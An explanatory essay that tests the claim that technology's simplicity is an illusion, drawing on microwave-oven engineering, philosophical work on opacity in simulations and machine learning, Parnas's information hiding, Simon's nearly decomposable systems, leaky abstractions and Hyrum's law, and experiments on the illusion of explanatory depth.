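# Is the simplicity of technology an illusion made for its users?

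## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Most people use technologies they could not build. A driver or a phone owner learns a few controls and rules, and leaves the rest to engineers. Many writers, in fields as different as product design and the philosophy of science, go further and conclude that the simplicity users see is an illusion, and that the science and engineering underneath are a messy patchwork that even the makers only partly understand. Some add that machine learning, in which a computer works out its own rules from data, is just the latest example. The claim in this form has no single author, and the people who argue for it often mean different things.

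A technology has *user-facing simplicity* when a person needs only a few controls and ideas to use it. *Opacity* is the degree to which a given person or group cannot know how a system produces its results. A microwave oven, for example, is very simple to use and quite opaque to most of its users.

### One device from both sides

The US Food and Drug Administration, which has regulated microwave ovens since 1971, covers most of what an owner needs to know on one web page. According to the FDA's *Microwave Ovens*, people should use containers of glass, paper, ceramic or suitable plastic, keep metal out, avoid heating water for longer than the manual recommends, and stop using an oven whose door does not close firmly. Owners also need to know how to use the timer and start button, but little else.

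The manufacturer of a microwave oven has to know more than its user. US regulations, published online in the eCFR, limit the radiation an oven may leak, measured 5 centimetres from its surface, to 1 milliwatt per square centimetre before it is sold and 5 milliwatts afterwards. The oven must have at least two interlocks, switches that cut off the microwaves when the door opens. The FDA also requires a monitor that stops the oven if an interlock fails.

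The microwaves in an oven come from a vacuum tube called the magnetron. They have a frequency of about 2.5 billion cycles a second and a wavelength of 12 centimetres, according to *On Tomonaga's Theory of Split-Anode Magnetrons* (2016). The tube has few parts. A heated rod, the cathode, gives off electrons inside a hollow metal cylinder, and a magnet bends their paths so that they loop around the rod on their way out. As they circle, they make cavities connected to that space resonate, much as a bottle does when someone blows across its neck. Working out the details took a large wartime effort. At the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone, over forty physicists and engineers spent more than four years on the tube, and much of what they learned existed only in their heads and notebooks (Collins, *Microwave Magnetrons*, 1948). Collins's handbook, which was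 meant to set it all down, runs to about 800 pages.

Even those 800 pages have gaps, some of which the contributors pointed out. Several streams of electrons, each with its own velocity, cross at any point in the tube, and nobody had an analytical method for handling them all together. To make progress, the theorists considered only one of the many rotating waves in the tube. They could only partly justify this step, though experiments confirmed some of its consequences.

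Nearly eighty years later, the theory is still unfinished. Most work on magnetrons relies on models more than eighty years old, according to *Physics of stabilization and dynamic control of CW magnetrons for superconducting accelerators* (2026), although the physicist Pyotr Kapitza published an approximate theory in 1962 and 1963. Standard practice is to run a magnetron above the threshold where it starts to oscillate by itself. In the paper's experiments, ordinary microwave-oven tubes started and ran stably below that threshold when given an outside signal at least a tenth as strong as the tube's own power. This matters for particle accelerators, some of which need the wave's timing to hold to a hundredth of a degree, a precision that heating food doesn't require.

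### Six claims in one

"The simplicity is an illusion" bundles together at least six statements, any of which could be true while others are false:

1. Much of the detail that makes a technology work lies out of its users' sight.
2. Makers put it there on purpose, for the users' sake.
3. Users therefore believe that they understand more than they do.
4. The makers do not fully understand the thing either.
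5. Opacity grows as technology advances.
6. Machine learning follows the same pattern.

A company might fully understand its product and hide how it works, or hide nothing and still not understand it. People who argue for the combined claim often show that users see little of how a product works, which hardly anyone disputes, and then assume the rest.

Part of the trouble is that "simple" can be confused with "intelligible". A thing is simple if it has few parts or few controls, and intelligible if someone can explain it to someone else. A magnetron is simple but, as Collins's contributors found, hard to explain. A mechanical typewriter has far more parts, yet a patient person can follow each linkage from key to paper by eye. So the number of controls on a machine doesn't show whether anyone understands how it works inside.

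A simple surface is an illusion only if it gives users false beliefs, and leaving things out is not enough to do that. The owner of a microwave oven may believe only that it heats food, that metal should stay out of it, and that a bent door is dangerous, but all three beliefs are true.

Some microwave owners hold false beliefs about how their ovens work. The FDA explains that microwaves do not make food radioactive and that ovens do not cook from the inside out. In thick food, the microwaves mainly heat the outer layers, and conduction carries the heat inward. It seems unlikely that either mistake comes from the control panel. Superheated water is a better example of how the oven could mislead its user. Water alone in a clean cup can pass its boiling point without bubbling, then erupt when someone stirs in instant coffee, and the agency has received reports of serious burns. The belief that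 still water has not reached its boiling point works well enough at a stove, but it fails here for reasons the user cannot see.

Relying on a machine one cannot explain also need not be a mistake. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that scientists can establish the reliability of a black box, a system they know only by its inputs and outputs, if they have independent checks on its results. An owner whose machine has heated dinner for ten years has more modest evidence of the same kind.

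### Opaque to whom, and why

Much of the later literature on opacity starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly those that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that "impossible" here means impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power.

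The word "all" makes this standard severe, because one missing element is enough to make a device opaque. On a literal reading, almost every device is opaque to almost everyone, including its makers, so the claim about makers is true without any study of makers. Humphreys left readers to define partial opacity for themselves. Beisbart (2021) raises a different objection in *Opacity thought through*, that the definition is too narrow to capture what makes simulations opaque.

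Whether a technology is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. An oven is opaque to most of its owners. It may well be opaque to any single engineer at the factory, since whoever designs the door seal need not understand the electron theory. Together, though, the engineers know all they need. Opacity to the whole community of experts is much rarer and more serious. Humphreys makes the same distinction. Scientists have long divided up their work so that no one person understands all of it, but many simulations are so fast and complex that no group of humans can in practice follow them. People who say that "nobody understands" some technology often have evidence only that no single engineer understands all of it.

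Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses slightly different categories. Opacity is "shallow" if only the users lack an explanation, as when a bank could find out why it refused someone a credit card but does not tell them. It is "standard" if the experts do not know either, and "deep" if their best efforts could never remove it. Müller takes the standard kind to be specific to machine learning, which seems too strong. Doboszewski and Elder quote the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who says that the developers of climate models do not always fully understand why the models succeed or fail, even though programmers wrote most of those models by hand. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, instead distinguish opacity "in practice" from opacity "in principle". They count undiscovered natural laws as opaque in principle, which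 groups a gap in knowledge that research might close with one that it never could.

Opacity has different causes as well. The usual reference is a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell on machine-learning algorithms, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises. Burrell named three sources:

- deliberate concealment by a company or a state;
- lack of technical training, since reading code is a specialist skill;
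- a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

Burrell separates the three kinds of opacity because they need different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts this reasoning. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and teaching deals with lack of training. Neither does much about the mismatch between the system's scale and human reasoning, because even a trained person with complete access faces more numbers than anyone can reason about.

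The magnetron has been through something like all of this. It began as a British military secret, and *On Tomonaga's Theory of Split-Anode Magnetrons* repeats a later description of its transfer to the United States as "the most valuable cargo ever brought to the shores of the United States". Collins's handbook made the knowledge public in 1948, but only people trained in physics could follow its equations. The crossing electron streams were too difficult even for physicists, who could not solve the tube's equations in full. That last parallel is loose, though, because they could write down the equations and say what every part of the tube was for.

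Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity of simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person studying them. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* argues that developers are to blame, because they could have kept their simulations understandable with good software engineering but did not. This second view could be tested by cleaning up the code and checking whether the opacity goes away.

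### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ, so its output is σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Engineers choose the network's layout, but training sets the weights. In training, as described in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026), an algorithm compares the network's answers with the right ones on a set of examples, scores the error with a "loss function" such as the squared difference, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Engineers then test the network on new examples and keep it if it does well. This process is *search*, which means finding an artifact by automatic trial against a score. In *design*,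 a maker builds the artifact from parts whose roles the maker has chosen and can state.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that technologies hide much of their detail is easy to check by comparing how much users and makers have to learn. For the oven, users have to learn one page and makers 800. A handloom would count against this claim, since a weaver can see and mend nearly every part of it, but few things sold today are much like a handloom.

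Testing whether makers hid the detail on purpose, for users, requires evidence of their motives, such as design papers, patents, advertisements, or an earlier model with more knobs. These records may well show some other motive. The microwave oven's walls, for example, are metal because metal reflects microwaves, which have to stay inside. Firms also hide details from competitors, and engineers hide them from one another through abstraction, which means describing a part by how it will behave and leaving out its inner workings.

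Testing a claim about users' beliefs requires measuring those beliefs. Showing that people cannot explain their ovens is not enough, because they may already know they can't. Psychologists can ask people to rate their understanding of a device, then have them explain it and rate their understanding again. A drop in the ratings indicates what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. But even a large drop would not show that the device's simple surface caused the illusion. Testing that would require comparable groups to use the same machine, one with a plain panel and the other with a more revealing one. If both groups overrated their understanding equally, the simple surface would not be the cause.

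Humphreys's "all" is too easy to satisfy when applied to the makers, and a fairer standard is whether they can predict what a change will do and find out why a failure happened. Evidence for the claim would include devices that worked for years under a wrong explanation or none, and rules of thumb that turn out to be unnecessary, like the magnetron's starting threshold. Evidence against it would include performance that matched engineers' advance calculations, and failures they traced to a definite cause. Knowledge spread across a team would be evidence for the claim about the single engineer but against the claim about the community. By this standard, the evidence from the magnetron is mixed. Its makers knew enough to produce over twenty types during the war, but their successors do not know enough to choose the right settings for every accelerator.

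Growth in opacity is hard to establish because it requires the same measure at different dates. Counting parts will not work, for the reason given in the typewriter example. Humphreys names the mid-1940s as a turning point, when electronic computers first let scientists automate the path from theory to application so that nobody could inspect parts of it. But explanations catch up with devices over time, which counts against a steady rise. Physicists understood magnetrons better after the wartime programme, so a given device can become less opaque with age while the newest devices become more so. Old technologies that nobody at the time could explain would also be evidence against a rise.

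The claim about machine learning depends on the claim about makers. If engineers as a community understood older technologies well, then networks that they cannot explain break the pattern. Earlier artifacts that baffled people with full access to them would be evidence of continuity. Stein and Raidl separate two things that people may fail to understand about a network, why it makes its predictions and how it learned to make them. They note that even designers who can watch every step of training may not understand the learning, and they think some of this opacity may be irreducible. Humphreys later gave neural networks their own category, "representational opacity", which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses. This opacity arises partly because the network builds its own features between input and output, and no engineer assigned them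 a meaning. If researchers can work out afterwards what those features are, a trained network is in roughly the position of the magnetron in 1940, which worked before its theory was ready.

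## The theory of hiding detail in engineering

Engineers hide detail from one another as well as from customers, often for reasons that have little to do with customers. The best-known account of those reasons comes from David Parnas, an academic who took a year's leave in 1969 to work at Philips Computer Industry in the Netherlands. *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (Parnas, 2002) traces the idea to a conversation over lunch.

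A colleague who was writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, asked the database expert what "opening" a file involved. The expert took a napkin and drew the layout of a control block, a table the database used to track a file. Parnas told them they would be sorry, but could not say why. The napkin went into a binder, and the compiler team made copies. Months later the database team changed the layout, nobody updated the napkin, and the two products failed to work together. Each change to the table now required changing the compiler too.

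The company thought standard documentation, with all design information open to everyone, would prevent such trouble. Parnas concluded instead that the compiler team should never have seen the layout, because it needed only a file-opening command that would keep working however the database stored its records. He called the principle *information hiding*, meaning that the programmers of each part keep to themselves the decisions most likely to change. In his 1971 paper on the subject, summarised in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), he argued that releasing such details outside the team does harm. Parnas recalls in *Successful Software Engineering Research* (1998) that people considered the idea subversive at the time. Fred Brooks called it "a recipe for disaster" in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects, but he retracted that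 in the anniversary edition.

### One program divided in two ways

The fullest argument is in Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which divides one small program in two ways. The program makes a keyword index, so that a reader can find a title under any of its words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end, so "History of Glass" also yields "of Glass History" and "Glass History of". Then it prints every version of every line in alphabetical order.

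Parnas thought most programmers would divide the work by steps. One module (a piece of the program that one person or group can write) reads the lines into memory. Three others work out the shifted versions, alphabetise them and print the result, and a fifth runs the other four in order. The modules exchange data through shared tables in memory, so everyone who writes a module has to know how the tables are laid out, including that the program packs four characters into each unit of storage.

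In the second division, each module hides a design decision. A line-storage module holds the text, and only the module's author needs to know how. Other programmers use functions such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r. The call is the same whether the module packs characters tightly, spreads them out or stores them outside main memory. Another module provides similar functions for the shifted lines, so the rest of the program can treat them as stored text even if the module computes each character on demand.

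Parnas compared what five plausible changes would require:

| Decision that changes | Modules affected if each module is a step | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a unit | All | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifted lines instead of storing them | Shifting, alphabetising, output | Shifting |
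| Alphabetising everything in advance | At least alphabetising and output | Alphabetising |

Both versions print the same index, and Parnas points out that even the final machine code could be identical. They differ in how much each programmer has to know. Someone looking up a title cannot tell which division the programmers chose, so the programmers did not hide the details for that person's sake, except in the loose sense that customers benefit when programs are easier to change.

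In the example's second division, the programmer who writes the printing module is not supposed to know how the program stores its text. So if a survey found that programmers didn't know how one another's modules worked, their ignorance might be a result of good practice.

The index program is a weak test of the method. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, and Parnas offers only a "subjective judgment" that the second version is easier to understand. In a class project that tested the method further, five groups of four students each took one module, and every student wrote a separate version of it without knowing which versions would have to work together. That made 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. The class tested 25 of them, chosen at random, and all eventually ran. This is decent evidence that people can build working programs while knowing little about each other's parts,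 although Parnas describes his early trials as informal and uncontrolled. Hiding detail also makes the program switch between modules more often, which slows it down unless a tool inserts the called code directly.

Thirty years later, Parnas complained that most commercial developers still did not hide information. Planning for change takes time, and a manager who pays for it may only be saving money for some other manager. At one firm he praised a program's structure, then learned that the maintenance programmers, who did not know the reason for it, had already changed it. If Parnas is right, much of the mess inside commercial software comes from hiding too little information.

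### The two watchmakers

Information hiding works only if a system can be divided into parts that depend little on one another. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human problem solving, had already asked in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why so many complex things can be divided this way. He drew so many examples from biology and society that Saltzer's *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (1996), written for computer engineering students at MIT, opens with the question of why the paper is in their course.

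Simon's answer begins with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When a call interrupts Hora, he loses only his work on the current subassembly. Each watch takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies.

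Suppose there is one chance in 100 of an interruption each time either of them adds a part. Tempus gets through a whole watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora completes a given subassembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, about nine times in ten. Simon compares their working times by multiplying three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every one that Tempus completes, which gives 1/111.
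- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' work and Hora about five, which gives 20.
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each completed assembly.

The product is (1/111) × 20 × 20,000, or roughly 3,600, which Simon rounds to 4,000. Writers still repeat that figure, as *Artificial Organisations* (2026) does, but it is about twice too high. Simon charges Hora five parts' work for every attempt, although nine attempts in ten succeed and take the full ten. The average number of parts a watchmaker must add to finish an assembly of n parts, counting all the failed attempts, is

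(1/0.99ⁿ − 1) / 0.01.

For Tempus, with n = 1,000, this comes to about 2.3 million. For Hora it is 10.6 per assembly, or about 1,170 per watch. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long to finish a watch, which is still slow enough to put him out of business.

The result depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If the chance of an interruption is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the same formula gives about 1,720 parts for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, so Tempus takes only about half as long again as Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster, with 1,000 parts to Hora's 1,110. Parnas's modules involve a similar trade-off, because dividing the program takes extra effort at the start and helps only if people later change their minds.

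The parable explains why complex things tend to have stable parts. Nobody in the story hides any detail, however, and Hora knows every part of the watch. Simon needs a further idea to explain why people can ignore what goes on inside those parts.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon asks the reader to imagine a building that loses no heat to the outside. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the temperatures within each room have nearly evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

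Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The rate is zero if they share no wall, large if they share a partition within a room, and small if the wall between them separates two rooms. If these rates are written in a grid with the cubicles listed room by room, the large ones fall in square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and every rate outside the blocks is smaller than some small ε. Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*. Over short periods each part behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it depends on them only through totals or averages.

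The second property lets people leave out detail. Once the temperatures of the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. For similar reasons, someone studying how two large molecules interact can usually ignore how each atomic nucleus in one affects each nucleus in the other.

Checking parts separately also saves an enormous amount of searching. Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by blind trial would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 are enough. An engineer who can test one component at a time has a similar advantage when looking for a fault.

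Simon wrote that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, though they are a vanishingly small share of all the systems one could imagine. He also saw that they might seem more common than they are, because people may fail to notice or understand complex systems that lack separable parts. Designers can keep the links between components weak, but training, not a designer, sets the weights of a neural network, so it takes research to find out whether such a network can be understood piece by piece.

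### Leaks and unintended promises

The walls in Simon's building let some heat through. The programmer Joel Spolsky made a similar point about software in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002), using the example of how computers send data over the internet.

The internet's basic method for sending data, called IP, uses small packets that may disappear, arrive damaged or turn up in the wrong order. A second set of rules, TCP, builds a reliable connection on top. The receiving computer checks the packets and puts them in order, and the sender resends any that went missing. A programmer fetching a web page can ignore the packets and treat the connection as a pipe, with data going in at one end and coming out at the other.

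An overloaded hub, a device that links the computers in an office, may start losing packets. The sender resends them, but the hub loses some of those too, so the page arrives complete but very slowly. Someone who knows only about the pipe cannot tell why. If a cable breaks, resending does not help and the page never arrives. In both cases the programmer has to learn about packets. Spolsky called this a leak and stated a general law: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

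Of these two failures, only the broken cable contradicts the statement that TCP always delivers, which Spolsky admits was a "little fib" for the sake of simplicity. The slow page is consistent with that statement, because TCP never guaranteed any particular speed. Several of his other examples also concern speed. Two database queries can return the same records, yet one may take thousands of times longer because of how the database carries it out. In such cases, the description of the results is accurate but leaves out something the user turns out to care about.

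Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the objection that Spolsky's law is "overly dogmatic". For instance, software for very large whole numbers gives the same answers however the processor multiplies. Spolsky could reply that big multiplications still take longer than small ones, or that the example is trivial, but if such replies are allowed, it is hard to see what would count against the law. It works better as a warning than as a law, since Spolsky collects examples but does not measure how often abstractions leak. The objector adds that without abstractions all code would be interdependent and impossible to maintain, which is Parnas's reason for wanting them.

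Spolsky concludes that abstractions save programmers time working but not time learning, because anyone who has to deal with a leak must understand the details the abstraction hides. That seems right for the person who has to repair the connection, but someone who only wants to read the page can call that person.

Leaks expose users to hidden detail they did not want, but users can also come to rely on such detail. According to Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, once enough people use a piece of software, somebody will depend on each behaviour that users can observe, whatever its makers promised.

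Sorting is a good example. If a program sorts a staff list by age, two people who are both 30 may come out in either order, and the standard for the C++ programming language doesn't specify which. But a given version of the sorting routine may well produce the same order every time, and programmers write tests that expect it. LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization* reports that Google found a couple of thousand of its tests depended on such unspecified orderings. LLVM, a software project that maintains a widely used C++ library, wanted to replace its sorting method. In the worst case, the old method's running time grew with the square of the number of items, n², while the standard required n log n. For a million items, that means about a trillion steps instead of 20 million. However, a new method might have put equal items in a different order and broken users' tests.

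LLVM's remedy was an optional setting that shuffles the items before sorting them, so that tests with a hidden dependence fail early and their owners can fix them. MaskRay's *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes similar measures inside the project's own code. For example, hash tables store items in an order that looks arbitrary, and since 2024 some builds of LLVM have changed that order each time the program runs. Hyrum's Law applies even to a changing order. Google's book on software engineering mentions programs that use a hash table's changing order as a crude source of random numbers and would break if the order became fixed.

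"Every" in Hyrum's law is surely an exaggeration, but a couple of thousand tests are enough to delay an improvement. Such changes matter to engineers because many opportunities to make software faster come from changing behaviour that users can see but nobody promised, as Kennelly (2025) notes in *Performance Tip of the Week #93*. He recommends relying on automatic safeguards because people eventually make mistakes.

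### When an abstraction misleads

Leaks and unintended dependence show that abstractions have limits, but not that they are false. Like the oven owner's few beliefs, an abstraction can leave out the mechanism and still be true under the conditions it is meant for. The theory of perfect gases, another of Simon's examples, treats molecules as if they did not affect one another. They do, but in a thin gas the effect is so small that the theory gives good approximate answers. Physicists who use it for thin gases are not under an illusion, because they know that it becomes less accurate as the gas gets denser.

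The accuracy of a description can depend on when it is used. One thermometer reading per room describes Simon's building well after the first few hours. In the first few minutes it could be badly wrong, because the air on the other side of a partition may be much hotter or colder, and someone who had only the room's reading could not tell.

The argument that simplicity is an illusion because engineers hide the details also needs the premise that users go beyond the abstraction's limits without knowing it. This can happen because nobody told them the limits. A programmer who has heard only that TCP is reliable may expect it to be fast. It can also happen when the limits are documented. The C++ standard never promised an order for equal items, but programmers who relied on one saw nothing go wrong until somebody tried to change the library. Shuffling equal items makes the limit visible to programmers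 who didn't learn it from the standard.

A defender of the illusion claim could reply that nobody can list every limit, because the makers do not know them all. Parnas's own example partly supports this reply. Every module of his keyword program relied on the text being strings of characters, so the program sorted lines by repeatedly comparing words letter by letter. Sorting the words once and numbering them in alphabetical order would have been much faster, but Parnas's interfaces prevented anyone from making that change within a single module. Parnas had designed the program to show how to hide such assumptions, and others had taught the principle with it for thirty years, but by 2002 only one person had noticed that he had failed to hide this one.

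That mistake wasted time and reduced flexibility, but the index was still correct. Other software has failed in use because it ran under conditions its designers had not considered, and they could hardly have warned users about a limit they did not know existed.

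## Experiments on what users and makers understand

Users who go beyond an abstraction's limits may do so because they think they know more about the system than they do. Psychologists have studied this overconfidence since 2002, mostly with household devices. In newer research on makers, experimenters let people improve a device, or find people who already make one, and then test whether they know why it works.

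### Rating, explaining and rating again

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They first taught their participants a scale from 1 to 7, with a crossbow as the example. As Wilson explains in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the instructions included pictures of what explanations at levels 1, 4 and 7 would look like. Without such training, participants could mean very different things by the same rating.

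*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then explained in writing how four of the items worked, step by step, and each step had to lead to the next. They next tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

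Rozenblit and Keil also tested facts (the names of capital cities), procedures (how to bake something) and stories (the plots of films), and the ratings for these fell little or not at all. General overconfidence should have affected those topics too. One plausible reason for the difference is that people who try to recall a capital city find out at once whether they know it. But someone who knows that a zipper's slider pushes the teeth together may not notice that this true answer leaves out what keeps them together.

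People's ratings of how well they understand a device often drop only slightly after they try to explain it. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, including a helicopter and a quartz watch, and then explain one of them. The average rating for the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, these people had not claimed to understand the devices thoroughly before they tried to explain one.

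The basic effect has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Fernbach and colleagues extended it to government policies in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013). Explaining how a policy works reduced people's confidence that they understood it and made their opinions more moderate. Listing reasons for supporting the policy did neither. The effect on opinions is doubtful, because Crawford and Ruscio (2021) reported three failed attempts to replicate it.

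### Drawing a bicycle

Because ratings show only what people think they know, Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, gave people a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. They then had to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, so that poor drawing would not count against them. Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a bicycle. The most common was running the chain around both wheels, where it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Some people drew a frame that joined the two wheels, which would make steering impossible.

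| Group | Made at least one drawing error | Chose at least one wrong picture |
|---|---|---|
| 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled | 44% | 40% |
| 94 similar people, told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% |
| 58 similar people who could look at a real bicycle | 16% | 12% |
| 68 cycling enthusiasts | 9% | 13% |

Lawson told the second group to think about what the chain does and how a rider steers, but this did not help. The second group did worse than the first, mainly because it included more women, and in both groups women made about three times as many errors as men. Nearly all the people who seldom cycled had learned to ride, and almost half owned a bicycle.

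Lawson's participants also rated their knowledge before and after the task. In the first group, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 4.5, a difference small enough to be chance, even though more than four in ten had drawn a machine that would not work properly. Higher ratings went with fewer errors, but only loosely. So a small drop in ratings doesn't mean that people understood the machine.

These errors may not matter much. People who could look at a bicycle did about as well as the enthusiasts, so most of the information is available to anyone standing next to one. Lawson suggests that people use the object itself as an external memory. A rider whose chain has come off can look at the bicycle and see where the chain goes. The owner of a microwave oven can't do the same, because almost nothing about the magnetron can be learned from looking at the outside.

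### What a falling rating measures

The usual interpretation is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of the thing they are explaining. Meyers and colleagues tested this by asking people to re-rate all six items on the list, including the five they had not explained. In two of their three experiments they added a control group, whose members explained nothing and instead copied out a paragraph describing a bedroom. The average ratings fell as follows:

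| Experiment | Item explained | Items not explained | All items, after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | no control group |
| 2. Six devices, clearer instructions | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3. Devices, natural events and policies | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People thought they knew less about how snow forms after trying to explain how a zipper works. They also lowered their ratings after copying out a description of a bedroom, though by less. Meyers and colleagues note that first answers to subjective questions are often higher than later ones, even when nothing happens in between. In the third experiment, ratings for the item people had explained fell by only 0.06 more than ratings for items in the control group. People who explained how a speedometer works rated their understanding of it slightly higher afterwards.

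These figures are rough. Each participant explained one item and left five unexplained, so the first column is based on far fewer ratings than the second. More people also seem to have dropped out of the groups that had to write explanations. Wilson adds that Meyers and colleagues put all the second ratings on one page, which may have encouraged people to compare the items.

Wilson used a design closer to the original, with six devices to explain and six others to re-rate, and ratings for the unexplained devices fell even further. In a second experiment, participants returned after a week. Part of the reduction had lasted, and it applied to devices they had not yet seen in the experiment. Noticing a gap in their knowledge of can openers would not easily explain why people were more modest a week later about a different device. They seem to have become more cautious in general or adopted a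 stricter standard for what counts as understanding.

The most serious objection to calling the effect an illusion is that people may apply a stricter standard the second time they rate their understanding. "How does this work?" can be a question about mechanism or about use. Someone who asks it while holding a phone and a wireless speaker probably wants to know how to connect them, not how radio waves work. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, argue that people's first rating is about what the device does and their second is about how its parts do it. If so, both ratings might be correct answers to different questions.

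*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) reports an earlier finding that people initially rate their understanding of a ballpoint pen lower when asked how its parts enable it to work than when asked simply how it works. Their ratings also drop less after they try to explain it. In one of the paper's own experiments, 381 students rated their understanding of 41 devices. Students who also judged true-or-false statements about unrelated mechanisms, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound, gave an average rating of 4.84. The average was 5.10 for students who judged statements about what things are for, and 5.11 for those who saw no statements. People seem to think about use unless something reminds them of mechanisms, although the mechanism statements were also harder and may simply have lowered the students' confidence.

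A change of standard probably does not explain the whole fall in ratings. Rozenblit and Keil's participants learned from the crossbow training what kind of understanding to rate before they rated anything. In their second and third experiments, Meyers and colleagues likewise told people before both ratings to consider whether they could explain each step from start to finish, and the ratings still fell further after explaining than after copying. In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, Wilson and Marsh found that people's judgments of how complete their own explanations were helped to predict how far their ratings would fall. This suggests that people were reacting to gaps they had noticed, though people applying a stricter standard would notice gaps as well.

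Wilson also discusses a weaker objection, regression to the mean, which is the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme the second time. Regression brings high ratings down but also low ratings up, so the group's average stays roughly the same. It could lower the average only if the experimenters had chosen people or devices with unusually high first ratings.

People overestimate their understanding of mechanisms, but the fall in their ratings is a poor measure of the overestimate. Part of the fall comes from being asked twice, and part probably comes from people interpreting the question differently the second time. The drawings in Lawson's study are better evidence of ignorance because a bicycle with a chain around both wheels would not work, whatever standard people use to rate their understanding.

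### Whether the simple surface is to blame

None of this shows that simple products cause the overestimate. People misunderstand even bicycles, whose working parts are almost all visible. The illusion also appears with tides, earthquakes and snow, which nobody designed. Rozenblit and Keil found it slightly larger for devices than for natural events, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They thought that confusing what a device does with how it works might be a small factor.

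Rozenblit and Keil also found that people gave higher first ratings of their understanding to devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones, which seems to count against blaming hidden parts for the illusion. They suggested that seeing a mechanism makes people think they understand it. However, Zemla and Corral point out that devices that show most of their parts also tend to have fewer of them. Can openers may get higher ratings than televisions simply because they are easier to understand.

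To avoid this problem, Zemla and Corral showed two groups of students the same 41 devices and changed only the pictures. One group saw each device whole, and the other saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with its hood open or a stapler in six pieces. The first group's average rating was 5.37 and the second's was 4.22. The first group gave higher ratings to every device except the spray bottle.

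This difference of more than a point is larger than any of the drops in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, and the experiment comes close to testing whether plain surfaces mislead people. But the 329 students looked at photographs of the devices and did not use them. No one measured what the students knew, so the lower ratings might have been more accurate, or the students might only have been intimidated. Zemla and Corral think the exposed parts made students consider mechanisms. They also allow that students may have seen parts they didn't recognise and reasonably concluded that they understood less than they had thought.

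In that second case, the overestimate would arise without the closed cover, which would only hide evidence that could correct it. A microwave oven's cover, for example, may leave its owner's overconfidence in place. This criticism of product design is more modest than the claim that simplicity is an illusion, and it fits the results better, because people can also be overconfident about bicycles, which have no cover.

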